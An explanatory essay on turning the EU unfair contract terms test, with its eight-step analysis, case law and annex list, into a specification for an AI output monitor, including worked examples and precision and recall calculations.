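# Using the unfair contract terms test to define what an AI monitor should flag

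## What an unfair term is and what an AI monitor does

The terms of service for a phone app often include a clause that lets the provider change or remove any feature at any time without giving a reason. A customer who bought a year's subscription for the offline maps could lose the maps in the second month and, under that clause, have no grounds for complaint. Customers don't bargain over the clause because the sign-up screen gives them no way to strike out a line, support staff have no authority to change the text for one person, and a subscription of a few euros a month isn't worth hours of negotiation. A rival app probably has much the same clause.

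European Union law treats such clauses as suspect. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) ("the Directive"), a term that the two sides did not individually negotiate is unfair if it is contrary to good faith and disadvantages the consumer through "a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations". The consumer is a natural person acting outside their trade, business or profession, and the other party is the trader. An imbalance is significant if the term puts the consumer in a seriously worse legal position than the default law would, meaning the national rules that apply when a contract does not address the point. Good faith means fair and equitable dealing, and the usual test is whether the trader could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in an individual negotiation. An unfair term does not bind the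 consumer, but the rest of the contract stands if it can work without that term. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including a power to alter the product or service unilaterally and without a valid reason, which closely matches the app clause.

Many people who run AI systems use a monitor, a system that reads an AI's outputs and decides which ones need a response. Somebody has to define what the monitor should look for, and the unfair-terms test is one candidate for that definition. The test is short and general, it comes with examples, and lawyers have argued over its meaning for three decades.

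### Why the law steps in

Standard terms spare both sides a negotiation over every purchase. But traders gain a considerable advantage by fixing the terms in advance, according to the European Commission's public summary, *Unfair contract terms directive*. *Unfair Terms* (2023), an overview by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, of its own case law, explains that consumers are protected because they have less bargaining power and less knowledge than traders. The app customer is weaker in both ways. More knowledge would not give the customer more bargaining power, since even a contract lawyer who reads every word of the terms cannot change them.

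The Council of the European Communities also had a commercial motive. In the recitals, which give the reasons for the Directive, it cited both abuse of power through one-sided standard contracts and the state of the single market. National laws on unfair terms differed widely, and shoppers who did not know another member state's law might avoid buying there. The Directive therefore sets a common minimum, which each country may exceed.

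The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a page on the EU's planned consumer legislation, lists situations that push users to accept unfair terms among current problems online. The Commission published its proposal for the act on 11 November 2026. The proposal would repeal the separate directive on unfair commercial practices and re-enact its substance as a regulation, and a companion proposal would amend the directives on consumer rights and electronic privacy. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) does not list the 1993 Directive among the acts to be repealed or amended, so the test stays as it is for now.

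### What a monitor receives, and why it needs a specification

A monitor flags an output when it decides that the output needs action, which may be a warning, a human review or a block. The technical report *SingGuard* (2026) gives a fairly typical account of a monitor's input. The monitor receives the user's query, any images, and the assistant's response if there is one to judge. It also receives the active policy, a list of rules that the operator can swap for another. It has no other information about the user, the company or the transaction unless somebody supplies it.

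The policy is one form of specification, which is a written definition of what the monitor should and should not flag. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two ways of using a policy. In the older method, people label thousands of examples under the policy, and a classifier is trained on them. The classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer it from the labels. In the newer method, the model takes the policy and the content together and returns a conclusion with its reasoning, so a developer can revise the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Both methods need a specification, even if the older one uses it only to instruct the labellers.

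Monitoring software doesn't come with a neutral specification. Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, uses its own list of harms unless the user overrides it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had to do so to test the model on the rules of the social network Bluesky. Publicly available safety datasets also categorize harms in different ways, and *Shieldstral* (2026), which introduces a monitor that takes its criteria as plain-language questions, concludes that no single set of categories suits everyone. Writing a good specification is hard even for experienced teams. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), when they fail to turn a broad goal into precise rules, the result is gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement, or overly broad filtering.

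### Counting a monitor's mistakes

We can count both a monitor's gaps and its excessive filtering. Suppose lawyers have determined that 10 of a company's 100 clauses are unfair and 90 are acceptable. A monitor flags 12 clauses, of which eight are unfair and four are acceptable. The two unfair clauses it missed are gaps, and the four acceptable clauses it flagged are excessive filtering.

| Measure | Meaning | In this count |
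|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all clauses that are truly unfair | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Recall | share of the unfair clauses that the monitor flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Precision | share of the flagged clauses that are truly unfair | 8 of 12, or 67% |
| False-positive rate | share of the acceptable clauses that the monitor flags | 4 of 90, or 4.4% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |

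F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a monitor can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A monitor that flagged all 100 clauses would have perfect recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but the F1 is 0.18. The share of correct decisions is a much worse guide, since a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 90 of the 100 clauses. Researchers also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Here the F1 for the "acceptable" class is 0.97, which brings the macro-F1 to 0.85, higher than the same monitor's F1 for unfair clauses.

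A low base rate of unfair clauses sharply reduces precision. If this monitor checks 1,000 clauses of which only 10 are unfair, with the same recall and false-positive rate as before, it still catches 8 unfair clauses but now also flags about 44 of the 990 acceptable ones. Precision drops from 67% to about 15%, so roughly six flags in seven are false alarms. One common remedy is to monitor in two stages. For some subjects, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers with high recall over everything and sends what they flag to a slower reasoning model. The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't catch items that the first stage missed.

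### Rules, standards and borrowing from the law

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, depends on a few stated facts, whereas a standard, such as a duty to drive with due care, requires judgement about all the circumstances. A rule is easy to apply and its results are easy to predict, but anyone who knows the rule can word a contract to avoid it. A standard can cover a clause that nobody thought of in advance, but two careful people may apply it differently.

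The Directive contains some of each. Its annex includes terms that exclude or limit a trader's liability for a consumer's death or injury, and a reader can nearly always tell from the clause alone whether it does this. The general definition is entirely a standard. Article 4(1) requires whoever applies it to consider the nature of the goods or services, the other terms of the contract, and all the circumstances in which the parties concluded the contract. The annex entry that fits the app clause falls between the two. Anyone can see from the wording that the provider alone decides on changes, but deciding what counts as a valid reason requires judgement.

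*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for taking AI specifications, such as a monitor's, from law. In a democracy, legislators make law through public procedures that citizens can follow and influence, while companies write most of today's AI specifications with little outside scrutiny. Courts then apply legal rules to real disputes, and their decisions build up into detailed guidance, whereas a developer's principle such as "uphold fairness" may come with only a handful of worked scenarios. The paper also points out that output filters such as Llama Guard already use categories with legal roots, including violent crime and defamation.

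In *RWE Vertrieb*, a 2013 Court of Justice case on the Directive, a German consumer association challenged a gas supplier's power to change its prices unilaterally, after four increases between 2003 and 2005. The supplier replied that its term merely referred to German legislation on standard-tariff customers, and that the Directive exempts terms that reflect mandatory law. The Court rejected this argument. The exemption exists because the legislature may be assumed to have balanced the two sides' interests in the contracts it was legislating for, but these customers were on a special tariff and had a different kind of contract. A policy team at an AI company would probably not think up both the supplier's argument and the Court's answer.

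The same case also shows the difficulty, because the wording of the price clause did not decide it. The Court had to know which tariff the customers were on and which contracts the legislation covered, and the parties told it. The recitals list similar facts for judges to consider when they assess good faith: how strong each side's bargaining position was, whether the consumer had some inducement to agree, and whether the trader supplied the goods to special order. A trader who claims that a standard term was negotiated has to prove it. A monitor hears no witnesses and cannot require anyone to prove a claim. This also somewhat weakens the argument from legitimacy, because legislators approved a test for courts to apply after hearing both sides, and a monitor would apply it without a hearing.

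### Four demands on a specification

A legal test must meet four requirements to serve as a monitor's specification. The monitor must have access to the facts that decide a case. The test must describe acceptable cases as well as bad ones. Different readers must reach the same answer when they apply it. The test must also cover the harms that the operator is worried about.

A monitor can detect that the app clause requires no reason for a change. But the text may not show whether the customer got the subscription at half price in return for accepting changes, because that is a fact about the sale.

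Descriptions of acceptable cases matter because many acceptable clauses look like unfair ones. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a monitor that can take such descriptions, since its custom policy can set out permitted content as well as safety requirements. The Directive supplies some of them. For instance, a trader may keep a right to change the conditions of an open-ended contract, provided that consumers get reasonable notice and are free to leave. As worded, this allowance covers changes to the contract's conditions but not to the product, and a monitor could easily confuse the two unless its policy explained the difference.

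There is some direct evidence on agreement between readers. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models turn each of ten provisions of EU law, including Article 3 of the Directive, into a logical tree, in which operators such as AND and OR join yes-or-no conditions and the root is the legal outcome. A solver then searched for combinations of facts on which two trees for the same provision gave different outcomes. It found at least one such combination for about half of the pairs that had enough common structure to compare.

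In one disputed case, a gym manager improvises a clause at sign-up that caps liability for injuries at €500. The new member has no chance to change it, and the gym cannot prove that any negotiation took place. The trees from Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 classify the term as unfair, but the tree from Kimi K2.5 does not, because it requires both that the gym drafted the clause beforehand and that it failed to prove negotiation. Vernie and Grabmair consider Kimi's version a plain error. The models worked from the bare article, with no recitals or case law, which may well have increased the disagreement. But the method also misses some disagreement because it treats the conditions at the bottom of a tree as true or false. It cannot detect when two readers differ over whether a particular clause is contrary to good faith, which is where one would expect a standard to cause the most difficulty.

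Kolt and colleagues concede that law does not address many moral questions, and they regard compliance with it as a lower bound for safe AI. The Directive covers even less, because it protects only consumers and only in their contracts. In a 2001 dispute over drinks machines that two companies had taken for their staff, the Court of Justice held that only natural persons can be consumers. The definition would therefore exclude an insult, a false medical claim, or a ruinous term in a contract with an incorporated family bakery.

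These demands conflict. If an operator limits the test to what a monitor can see in the text, readers will probably agree more often, but the test will lose some of the breadth that made a standard attractive.

### Two uses of the test

How much all this matters depends on what the monitor is judging. In one use, a trader asks an AI model to draft contract terms, such as the conditions for a subscription, and a monitor checks the draft. If the trader then offers those terms to consumers, the Directive applies to them as it would to any other terms prepared in advance, and a flag amounts to a prediction of what a court would decide. The closest experiment to this use is *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), which puts a version of the standard into a model's prompt and has the model sort terms-of-service clauses. The grounds for calling a clause unfair include one-sided changes to service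 features.

The other use applies the test by analogy to any AI output. Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and its chatbot tells the passenger about a voucher without mentioning the right to a refund. The answer is not a contract term, so a court could not strike it out under the Directive. A monitor could still check whether the answer leaves the passenger seriously worse off than the ordinary rules would, and whether the passenger would have accepted it if they had known about the refund. Someone would first have to decide what takes the place of the contract, the default law and the negotiation. As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply the full test to AI outputs in general, so the case for the analogy rests on reasoning from the law. Measuring the monitor's performance is also harder, because no court rules on whether a chatbot's answer is an unfair term, and the labels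 needed to calculate recall would have to come from elsewhere.

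## Writing the general test as a sequence of questions

Judges decide whether the Directive covers a term before they consider whether the term is fair. Sitnik's *Intricacies of Significant Imbalance as the Cornerstone of Protection Against Unfair Terms* describes this as a procedural inquiry followed by a substantive one. A specification for a monitor can keep the same order, which saves work because the monitor can skip the question of good faith, usually the hardest to answer, for any term outside the Directive.

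The table turns Articles 1 to 5 into eight questions. The Directive does not number its steps, and another lawyer might divide them differently.

| Question | Where the answer lies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the contract between a trader and a consumer? | Mostly outside any document, since it depends on why each side made the contract | If not, the test does not apply |
| 2. Could the consumer influence the substance of the term? | Outside any document, though a standard form is strong evidence | If so, the test does not apply |
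| 3. Does the term only reflect a legal rule for this kind of contract? | National law, read against the clause | If so, the test does not apply |
| 4. Is it a core term in plain language? | The clause, the rest of the contract, and what the trader told the consumer before the sale | If so, the term is exempt, unless national law allows review |
| 5. Is the consumer worse off than under the default law? | National law, read against the clause | If not, the term is not unfair |
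| 6. Is the worsening serious? | The clause and national law | If not, the term is not unfair |
| 7. Could the trader reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed in an individual negotiation? | Mostly outside any document | If so, the term is not unfair |
| 8. Do the other terms, or the circumstances at signing, change the answer on seriousness or good faith? | The rest of the contract, and outside any document | If not, the term is unfair |

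Answering the question in each row requires information from outside the clause. A monitor that receives one clause at a time therefore has to make assumptions at every step, and its specification should state them. The specification should also let the monitor answer "unknown" and name the missing fact, so that it doesn't have to guess.

### Whether the Directive applies

Traders include organisations that few people would call businesses. The Court of Justice held in 2018 that a Belgian college was a trader when it let a student pay registration fees and the cost of a study trip in instalments, because the repayment plan was ancillary to its teaching. When an energy company lent an employee money to buy a home, the company was a trader and the employee was a consumer, although lending was not the company's main business. Employment contracts are outside the Directive. An association of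 flat owners in Milan was not a consumer, because it was not a natural person, but the Court allowed Italian judges to extend the protection to it. A heating contract with such an association could therefore pass the first question in one country and fail it in another.

Article 3(2) treats a term as not individually negotiated if the trader drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence it. Negotiating one point does not exempt the rest of a standard form. In one case, a Spanish bank renegotiated a minimum interest rate with a borrower, who signed a new agreement that also waived her claims over the old rate. The Court held that even these new terms might not count as individually negotiated, and that the national court had to check whether she could influence them. Because the trader bears the burden of proof, a monitor can reasonably assume that nobody negotiated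 a standard term unless it has evidence to the contrary.

The exemption for terms that reflect mandatory law also covers terms that repeat a default rule, even though the parties were free to replace that rule. The Court applied it this way in *Banca Transilvania* (2020). This fits the rest of the test, because a term that repeats the default law cannot leave the consumer worse off than that law would. But the rule has to apply to the contract, which is why the gas supplier in *RWE Vertrieb* could not rely on the exemption. A term is also not exempt just because the law permits it. One Spanish mortgage used an official interest-rate index that the law allowed but did not require, and the Spanish court estimated that the index cost borrowers about €18,000 to €21,000 more per loan than the usual one. The Court indicated that the term was open to review, subject to the Spanish court's reading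 of the national rules.

Under Article 4(2), if the wording is plain, judges do not review the main subject matter of the contract or whether the price is a fair exchange for what the consumer gets. The Council of the European Communities gave insurance as an example in the recitals. Insurers account for limits on cover when they calculate the premium, so a judge who struck out a clear exclusion for floods would give the customer cover they had not paid for.

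The Court of Justice reads this exemption strictly, and it can be hard to tell which terms it covers. In a Romanian case, *Andriciuc* (2017), borrowers had to repay their loans in Swiss francs, and the Court treated that obligation as part of the main subject matter. In the Hungarian case *Kásler* (2014), the dispute was about the exchange rate the bank used to calculate the instalments. The Court left it to the Hungarian judges to decide whether this was an essential obligation, but it ruled out treating the difference in exchange rates as the price of a service, because the bank supplied no currency exchange. A monitor with a rule like "skip anything about money" would miss many reviewable terms. National law can also remove the exemption, as the Court confirmed in a 2010 case about Spanish mortgages.

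### What plain language requires

*Kásler* also illustrates what "plain" means. The bank lent 14.4 million forints, about €47,000, and used its buying rate for francs to record the debt as 94,240.84 francs. It then used its selling rate to calculate each monthly instalment in forints. If the selling rate was 2% higher than the buying rate, borrowers who repaid the whole loan on the first day would have owed 288,000 forints more than they had received.

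The Court required that an average consumer, reasonably well informed and observant, be able to work out how the mechanism would affect the total cost of the loan. It was not enough that the words "buying rate" and "selling rate" were easy to understand. To decide whether a consumer could work out the effect, the national court had to consider the bank's advertising and what it told the borrowers during negotiations, as well as the contract. A monitor can check whether a clause is readable, but it often won't have the sales material.

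In *RWE Vertrieb*, the Court applied a similar idea to price changes. It accepted that a gas supplier with open-ended contracts has a legitimate interest in changing its prices, but the contract must set out the reason for a change and the method of calculating it, so that customers can foresee possible changes to their bills. In principle, good notice of each increase does not make up for leaving this information out of the contract. Customers must also be able to use their right to leave in practice. A right to cancel is little use if there is no other supplier to switch to, and the contract will not show whether there is one.

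An opaque term is not necessarily unfair. In *D.V.* (2023), a Lithuanian lawyer had charged a consumer €100 an hour under five contracts, and the lower courts found the price term unfair and cut the claimed fees in half. A client who knows only the hourly rate can't estimate the total bill. The Court held that the hourly rate was part of the main subject matter, and that a lack of transparency did not by itself make the term unfair unless national law expressly provided for that. Lack of clarity removes the exemption for core terms, so the judge has to apply the rest of the test, where it may also count against the trader on good faith. A monitor that flagged every unclear price as unfair would be stricter than the Directive.

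Under Article 5, the meaning most favourable to the consumer prevails when a term is ambiguous. This rule does not apply when consumer bodies challenge terms drawn up for general use. A monitor checking a draft is closer to that kind of challenge than to an ordinary dispute, so it should probably consider the harsher reading as well. If it always chose the favourable reading, it would approve ambiguous clauses that the trader could later enforce in their harsher sense against customers who never go to court.

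### Comparing the term with the default law

The method for finding an imbalance comes from *Mohamed Aziz v Caixa d'Estalvis de Catalunya, Tarragona i Manresa (Catalunyacaixa)* (*Aziz*), a 2013 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Mohamed Aziz had borrowed €138,000 against the family home, fell behind in 2008, and lost the home after an auction with no bidders. The Spanish court asked how to judge several terms of the loan. The Court of Justice replied that a judge must compare the contract with the default law to determine whether, and how far, the contract leaves the consumer worse off. The judge should also consider what legal means the consumer has to stop the use of unfair terms.

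Comparing a term with national law gives the word "imbalance" a fixed reference point. Without one, a reader would have to weigh the trader's rights directly against the consumer's, and it is hard to know how many rights of one kind balance a duty of another. But the comparison depends on law that the contract does not reproduce. Without that law, a monitor can only compare the term with a general impression of what is normal. The comparison is also less certain when national law has no specific rule for a new kind of service, because a lawyer would then have to argue from general contract law.

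Most terms depart from the default law, but a term is unfair only if the departure is serious. In *Constructora Principado SA v José Ignacio Menéndez Álvarez* (2014), a year after *Aziz*, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a contract for the purchase of a home. The buyer had paid €1,000 for a municipal tax on the rise in land value and €223.87 to connect the water and drains, although the law made the seller responsible for both costs. The total was small next to the price of a home, and the appeal court in Oviedo asked whether the burden had to be large relative to the transaction.

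The Court of Justice held that an imbalance can be significant because of the damage to the consumer's legal position alone, if that damage is serious enough. The damage may be a restriction on a right, an obstacle to using one, or an extra obligation that national law does not impose. A trader therefore cannot defend a term merely by pointing out that it costs little. But the Court listed kinds of damage without giving a scale for measuring their seriousness, so two careful readers can agree that a term adds an obligation and still disagree about whether the damage is serious enough. A specification will need worked examples of damage that is serious enough and damage that is not.

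The disputed clause also stated that the seller had set the price on the basis that the buyer would pay the tax. If true, the buyer might have got a lower price in return. A monitor would need the seller's pricing records, or at least the prices of similar homes, to know whether the price was reduced.

Compliance with national law does not guarantee that a term is fair either. After *Aziz*, Spain amended its consumer legislation, and banks later relied on national criteria for default interest on mortgages. The Court held that a judge could still find a term unfair when it met those criteria, as Agence Europe reported in *Clause may be unfair even if it complies with national law* (2015). A monitor should therefore not treat a term as fair just because it is within the legal maximum.

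### What the consumer would have agreed to

The usual test of good faith also comes from *Aziz*. It is based on an imagined individual negotiation, so it doesn't matter whether the consumer actually agreed. Mr Aziz signed the loan in front of a notary, which is good evidence that he accepted the contract, but he might well have refused the default interest if he could have done so and kept the loan.

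The weakness of the imagined negotiation is that many people would accept a bad term for a low enough price, so the answer depends on what else the trader offers. The sensible approach is probably to hold the actual price and the rest of the deal constant and consider only this term. The recital on good faith supports that reading, since one of its factors is whether the consumer had an inducement to agree. If the trader actually offered a discount for accepting the term, the discount is part of the deal. The same recital requires an overall evaluation of the different interests involved, so the trader's legitimate interests also count, such as a bank's interest in having its borrowers pay on time.

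British judges described good faith in more detail before *Aziz*. In *Director General of Fair Trading v First National Bank Plc* (2001), a House of Lords judgment reproduced in Legal Guide's *Mortgage Clauses*, Lord Bingham divided it into open dealing and fair dealing. Open dealing means that the terms are full, clear and legible, contain no hidden traps, and give suitable prominence to anything that might hurt the customer. Fair dealing means that the trader does not exploit the customer's need, inexperience or weak bargaining position, even unconsciously. Lord Steyn rejected the bank's argument that good faith mainly concerned how the contract was negotiated. He also acknowledged that good faith and significant imbalance overlap to a large extent.

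That overlap matters when a language model applies the questions one by one. A very harsh term is evidence that no consumer would have agreed to it, so the answers to questions 6 and 7 are not independent. If the monitor counts them as separate evidence, its confidence will be too high.

### The date of the contract and the other terms

Under Article 4(1), the judge assesses a term as of the date the parties made the contract, not by how the trader later uses it. The borrowers in *Andriciuc* suffered when the franc rose years after they signed, and the Court held that a term may create an imbalance that appears only during the life of the contract. The national court had to consider what the bank, with its expertise, knew at the outset about exchange-rate risk. This timing suits a monitor fairly well, because the monitor can judge a power in a draft contract without waiting to see whether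 the trader uses it.

The judge must consider the contract's other terms and those of any contract on which it depends. Another term may soften the disputed one or make it much worse. The seller in *Constructora Principado* argued that judges should weigh the contract as a whole, but in a later case the Court described the Directive's purpose as preventing imbalances to the consumer's detriment more than guaranteeing an overall balance. That suggests a trader can't excuse a harsh term by being generous on an unrelated point.

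### Default interest of 18.75%

The loan to Mr Aziz shows how to apply the questions. Clause 6 automatically charged him 18.75% a year, without notice, on any sum he did not pay when due. He was a consumer borrowing against his family home, the lender was a bank, and nothing in the judgment suggests he had any say in the rate. According to the Spanish court, the law set no clear limit on default interest for mortgage loans, so the clause did not reflect a mandatory rule. Interest that falls due only on default is also not the price of the loan. Lord Bingham had reached the same conclusion about a default clause in *First National Bank*. The term therefore needs a full assessment.

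The Court of Justice of the European Union directed the Spanish judge to compare the clause's interest rate with the statutory rate, and to determine whether the clause's rate was higher than necessary to achieve its purpose. The judgment doesn't give the statutory rate. If it was 5%, paying €1,000 a year late would cost €187.50 under the clause and €50 under the default law.

Clause 6a makes this much more serious because it let the bank demand the whole loan if the borrower missed part of a payment. Once the bank did so, the full amount was overdue. The bank claimed about €139,700 in principal, on which a year's interest would be about €26,200 at 18.75%, compared with €7,000 at 5%. A monitor that read clause 6 alone would miss most of the burden.

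On good faith, the bank could fairly want a rate high enough to discourage late payment. But it already had the house as security and the power to call in the loan, and a borrower who was free to bargain would hardly have accepted nearly four times the statutory rate as well. On the assumed figures, the term is unfair. Spain's Supreme Court later adopted a test that makes default interest unfair if it is more than two percentage points above the loan's ordinary rate. A rate of 18.75% would pass this test only if the ordinary rate was at least 16.75%. In a later Spanish case involving Banco Santander, Mondaq reports ordinary rates of 8.50% and 11.20% on unsecured loans, with default rates of 18.50% and 23.70%.

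The same term in the same contract would very probably be fair in a country with high inflation where the law set interest on late payments at 18%, because it would add only three-quarters of a percentage point to that rate. A monitor that does not know which country's law applies, or what rate that law sets, has no sound basis for judging the term fair or unfair.

Mr Aziz had challenged a different clause, which let the bank certify the amount of the debt by itself. The Court held that a national judge who has the necessary legal and factual information must examine all the terms covered by the Directive, even those the consumer has not challenged. A monitor should likewise read the whole contract, but reach a verdict only where it has the necessary information.

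### The power to change the app

Applying the questions to the app provider's unrestricted power to change or remove features reveals a different missing fact. The customer who paid for a year of offline maps was a consumer and had no chance to negotiate. We assume that no statute gives providers such a power. The description of the maps is part of the main subject matter, but a power to remove them later is better seen as a separate term. Even if a court disagreed, the clause would probably not qualify as plain because, although the words are simple, the customer cannot foresee which features will go, or why.

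Assume that, without the clause, the default law would hold a provider to the features it sold for as long as the customer has paid for them. The clause lets the provider remove the main feature of a service that the customer has already paid for or must keep paying for. This seriously restricts the customer's right to receive what they bought, whatever the subscription costs. In an individual negotiation, a customer who wanted the maps would surely not have agreed to let the provider delete them without reason or refund. The term is therefore unfair, even if the provider never deletes anything.

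The annexed list supports the same conclusion because it includes powers of this kind. The provider could not rely on the list's exception for changes to the conditions of an open-ended contract, because a one-year subscription is not open-ended.

Suppose, though, that a later clause lets the provider remove a feature only if a supplier ends its licence or a security fault makes the feature unsafe. The provider must give 30 days' notice, and the customer may cancel and get a refund for the unused months. The customer can now foresee the reasons for removal and has a practical way to leave. A reasonable customer might well accept this, because no provider can promise to keep a map licence that somebody else controls. The term would probably be fair. The later clause reverses the verdict but may be several pages away, so a monitor needs the full terms.

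A large discount could also change the answer. If the provider sold one subscription at full price with guaranteed features and another at half price without the guarantee, customers who chose the cheaper one would have had an inducement to accept the risk.

### Why the verdict belongs to national courts

Neither worked example has an official answer from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Aziz*, the Court explained the criteria and left the Barcelona court to apply them. It had set out this division of work in *Freiburger Kommunalbauten GmbH Baugesellschaft & Co. KG v Ludger Hofstetter* (2004). A German builder had sold a parking space under a term that required the buyers to pay the full price before construction, in return for a bank guarantee that covered their claims if the builder failed to perform or performed badly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court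 directly whether the term was unfair.

The Court of Justice declined to decide whether the term was unfair. It held that it could interpret the general criteria but should not apply them to a particular term, because that depends on the circumstances of the case. For the parking space, paying first reversed the order of performance under German law, which hurt the buyers, while the guarantee helped them. How much the guarantee helped depended on what claims German law gave them against the builder. The consequences of a term under national law are part of the test, and a judge in Luxembourg was poorly placed to work them out.

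One exception is *Océano Grupo* (2000), in which companies had sold encyclopaedias on terms that sent every dispute to the courts of Barcelona, where the sellers had their main place of business and none of the buyers lived. The Court itself held that such a term was unfair if the parties had not individually negotiated it. The term made it harder for consumers to defend themselves and easier for the sellers to sue, and it is hard to think of a national rule that would make this a fair exchange.

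The division of work means that a monitor has no single correct label for most clauses across the EU. A Spanish court might find a clause unfair and a German court might find it acceptable, with both applying the Directive properly. The specification therefore has to name the governing law. Otherwise, the monitor and a lawyer may disagree about a clause only because they are applying the law of different countries.

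### One clause before three courts

Naming the country does not remove every disagreement, as the litigation in *First National Bank* shows. The case arose under the British regulations that implemented the Directive. For consumer contracts made since October 2015, the UK test is in Part 2 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 (Palmer and Moses, *Unfair Terms in Consumer Contracts*, 2019). The bank's standard loan agreement let it charge interest until the borrower had repaid everything, even after winning a court judgment for the debt. Without such a clause, a lender on this kind of loan could not get interest for the period after a county court judgment.

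One couple had borrowed £3,000 for home improvements, plus £443.70 for insurance. They fell behind, and a court ordered them to pay £3,953.11 at £4.18 a month, which would have taken 78 years. The contractual interest would keep growing even if they paid every instalment on time. The Director General of Fair Trading, the official responsible for enforcing the regulations, asked for an injunction against the clause that allowed this.

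The trial judge found the term fair, because borrowers who had received a full explanation would not have objected to paying interest until they cleared the debt. The Court of Appeal found it partly unfair. County courts could reschedule such loans and reduce the interest, but they often ordered instalments without considering those powers, and the term then came as an unpleasant surprise to borrowers. The House of Lords sided with the trial judge. Lord Bingham said the basic bargain was that the borrower repaid the loan with interest, and neither side could have supposed that the bank would willingly give up any principal or interest. He accepted that the borrowers' situation was unacceptable, but he attributed it to the lack of safeguards after default rather than to the term.

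Lord Bingham also considered the wording of the test "clear and not reasonably capable of differing interpretations", and saw no need to consult the Court of Justice. Yet the courts below had reached opposite results on the same clause under the same national law. Readers can agree on what the test means and still apply it differently, which limits how consistent we can expect a monitor to be.

*Aziz* might have changed the reasoning, though perhaps not the result. The Director General's lawyer argued that the clause left borrowers significantly worse off than they would have been without it. Lord Steyn agreed that they were worse off, but attributed this to the statutory order that denied lenders interest after judgment. Under *Aziz*, the judge must compare the term with the default law, which includes such an order, so it is hard to dismiss the disadvantage on that ground. The bank could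 still have won on good faith, since Lord Bingham's account of the bargain resembles an imagined negotiation in which the borrower would have accepted the term.

The British judges also had no individual consumer to consider, because the Director General was challenging the clause in general. Lord Bingham gave little weight to whether a borrower had an inducement to agree or had placed a special order, and considered the position of typical parties when they made the contract. Lord Steyn approved of this approach for such challenges. A monitor that checks a draft has no customer to consider yet either, so its specification can describe the typical sale. For the app, that might be a sale to a private individual in Spain who pays for a year in advance at the normal price and cannot change the terms. The monitor can then answer most of the eight questions for that customer, and a reviewer who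 knows that the real sale was different can see which answers to revisit.

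## Turning the lists of suspect terms into flagging rules

Answering eight questions about every clause takes time, and many of the answers depend on facts that a monitor may not have. Comparing each clause with a list of suspect terms looks quicker. The main list is the Annex to *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993), which has seventeen items, lettered (a) to (q), in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Each item covers terms with a particular "object or effect", so a mildly worded clause can match if it has the listed effect.

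The table groups the items by what the terms do. The last column shows what a reader would still have to judge or find out after reading the clause.

| Group | Item | What the term does | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | (a) | Limits liability for a consumer's death or injury caused by the trader | Very little |
| Liability | (b) | Limits the consumer's rights when the trader performs badly or not at all | "Inappropriately" |
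| Liability | (n) | Frees the trader from its agents' promises, or makes its promises depend on a formality | Very little |
| Liability | (o) | Makes the consumer perform even if the trader does not | Very little |
| Liability | (p) | Lets the trader transfer the contract without the consumer's consent | Whether the transfer may weaken the consumer's guarantees |
| Control | (c) | Binds the consumer while the trader can choose whether to perform | Very little |
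| Control | (f) | Lets only the trader end the contract at will, or keep money for services it has not supplied | Very little |
| Control | (g) | Lets the trader end an open-ended contract at short notice | "Reasonable notice", "serious grounds" |
| Control | (h) | Renews a fixed-term contract unless the consumer objects by a deadline | "Unreasonably early" |
| Control | (i) | Binds the consumer to terms they could not read beforehand | "Real opportunity" |
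| Control | (j) | Lets the trader change the contract terms | "Valid reason" |
| Control | (k) | Lets the trader change the product or service | "Valid reason" |
| Control | (l) | Lets the trader set or raise the price later, with no right to cancel | "Too high" |
| Control | (m) | Lets the trader alone decide whether the goods conform or what the contract means | Very little |
| Payment | (d) | Lets the trader keep a withdrawing consumer's money, with no equivalent if the trader withdraws | Very little |
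| Payment | (e) | Makes a consumer who breaks an obligation pay compensation | "Disproportionately high" |
| Legal action | (q) | Excludes or hinders the consumer's access to legal remedies | "Unduly", and who normally bears the burden of proof |

Seven of the seventeen leave little to judge. The other ten bring back the kind of question that the list seemed to avoid.

### What a match proves

Under Article 3(3), the Annex is an "indicative and non-exhaustive" list of terms that may be unfair, so a term that matches the list is not necessarily unfair. In *Lovasné Tóth* (2019), a case about a Hungarian mortgage loan, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that item (q) does not in itself ban terms that shift the burden of proof to the consumer. National legislators may ban such terms outright, but otherwise a judge has to apply the general test. The Court also held that item (q) does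 not cover a term that leads consumers to believe they have fewer remedies but does not change their legal position.

A term that does not match anything in the Annex may still be unfair. The clause in *Constructora Principado* that made a home buyer pay the seller's municipal tax does not fit any of the seventeen items, yet the Court treated it as open to challenge. A monitor that checked only the Annex would not have flagged it.

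### From nearly mechanical to vague

Item (a) is about as close as the Annex comes to a rule. The gym's €500 cap on liability for injuries matches it, regardless of what the member paid or how the sale went. But searching for the words "death" and "injury" would be a poor way to apply it. The search would flag the many contracts stating that nothing in them limits the trader's liability for death or injury. It would miss "We accept no liability for any loss, however caused", which would exclude liability for a broken leg. A ski resort might also disclaim liability for collisions between skiers, which is outside item (a) unless the resort's own act or omission caused the injury. A language model can probably distinguish these clauses.

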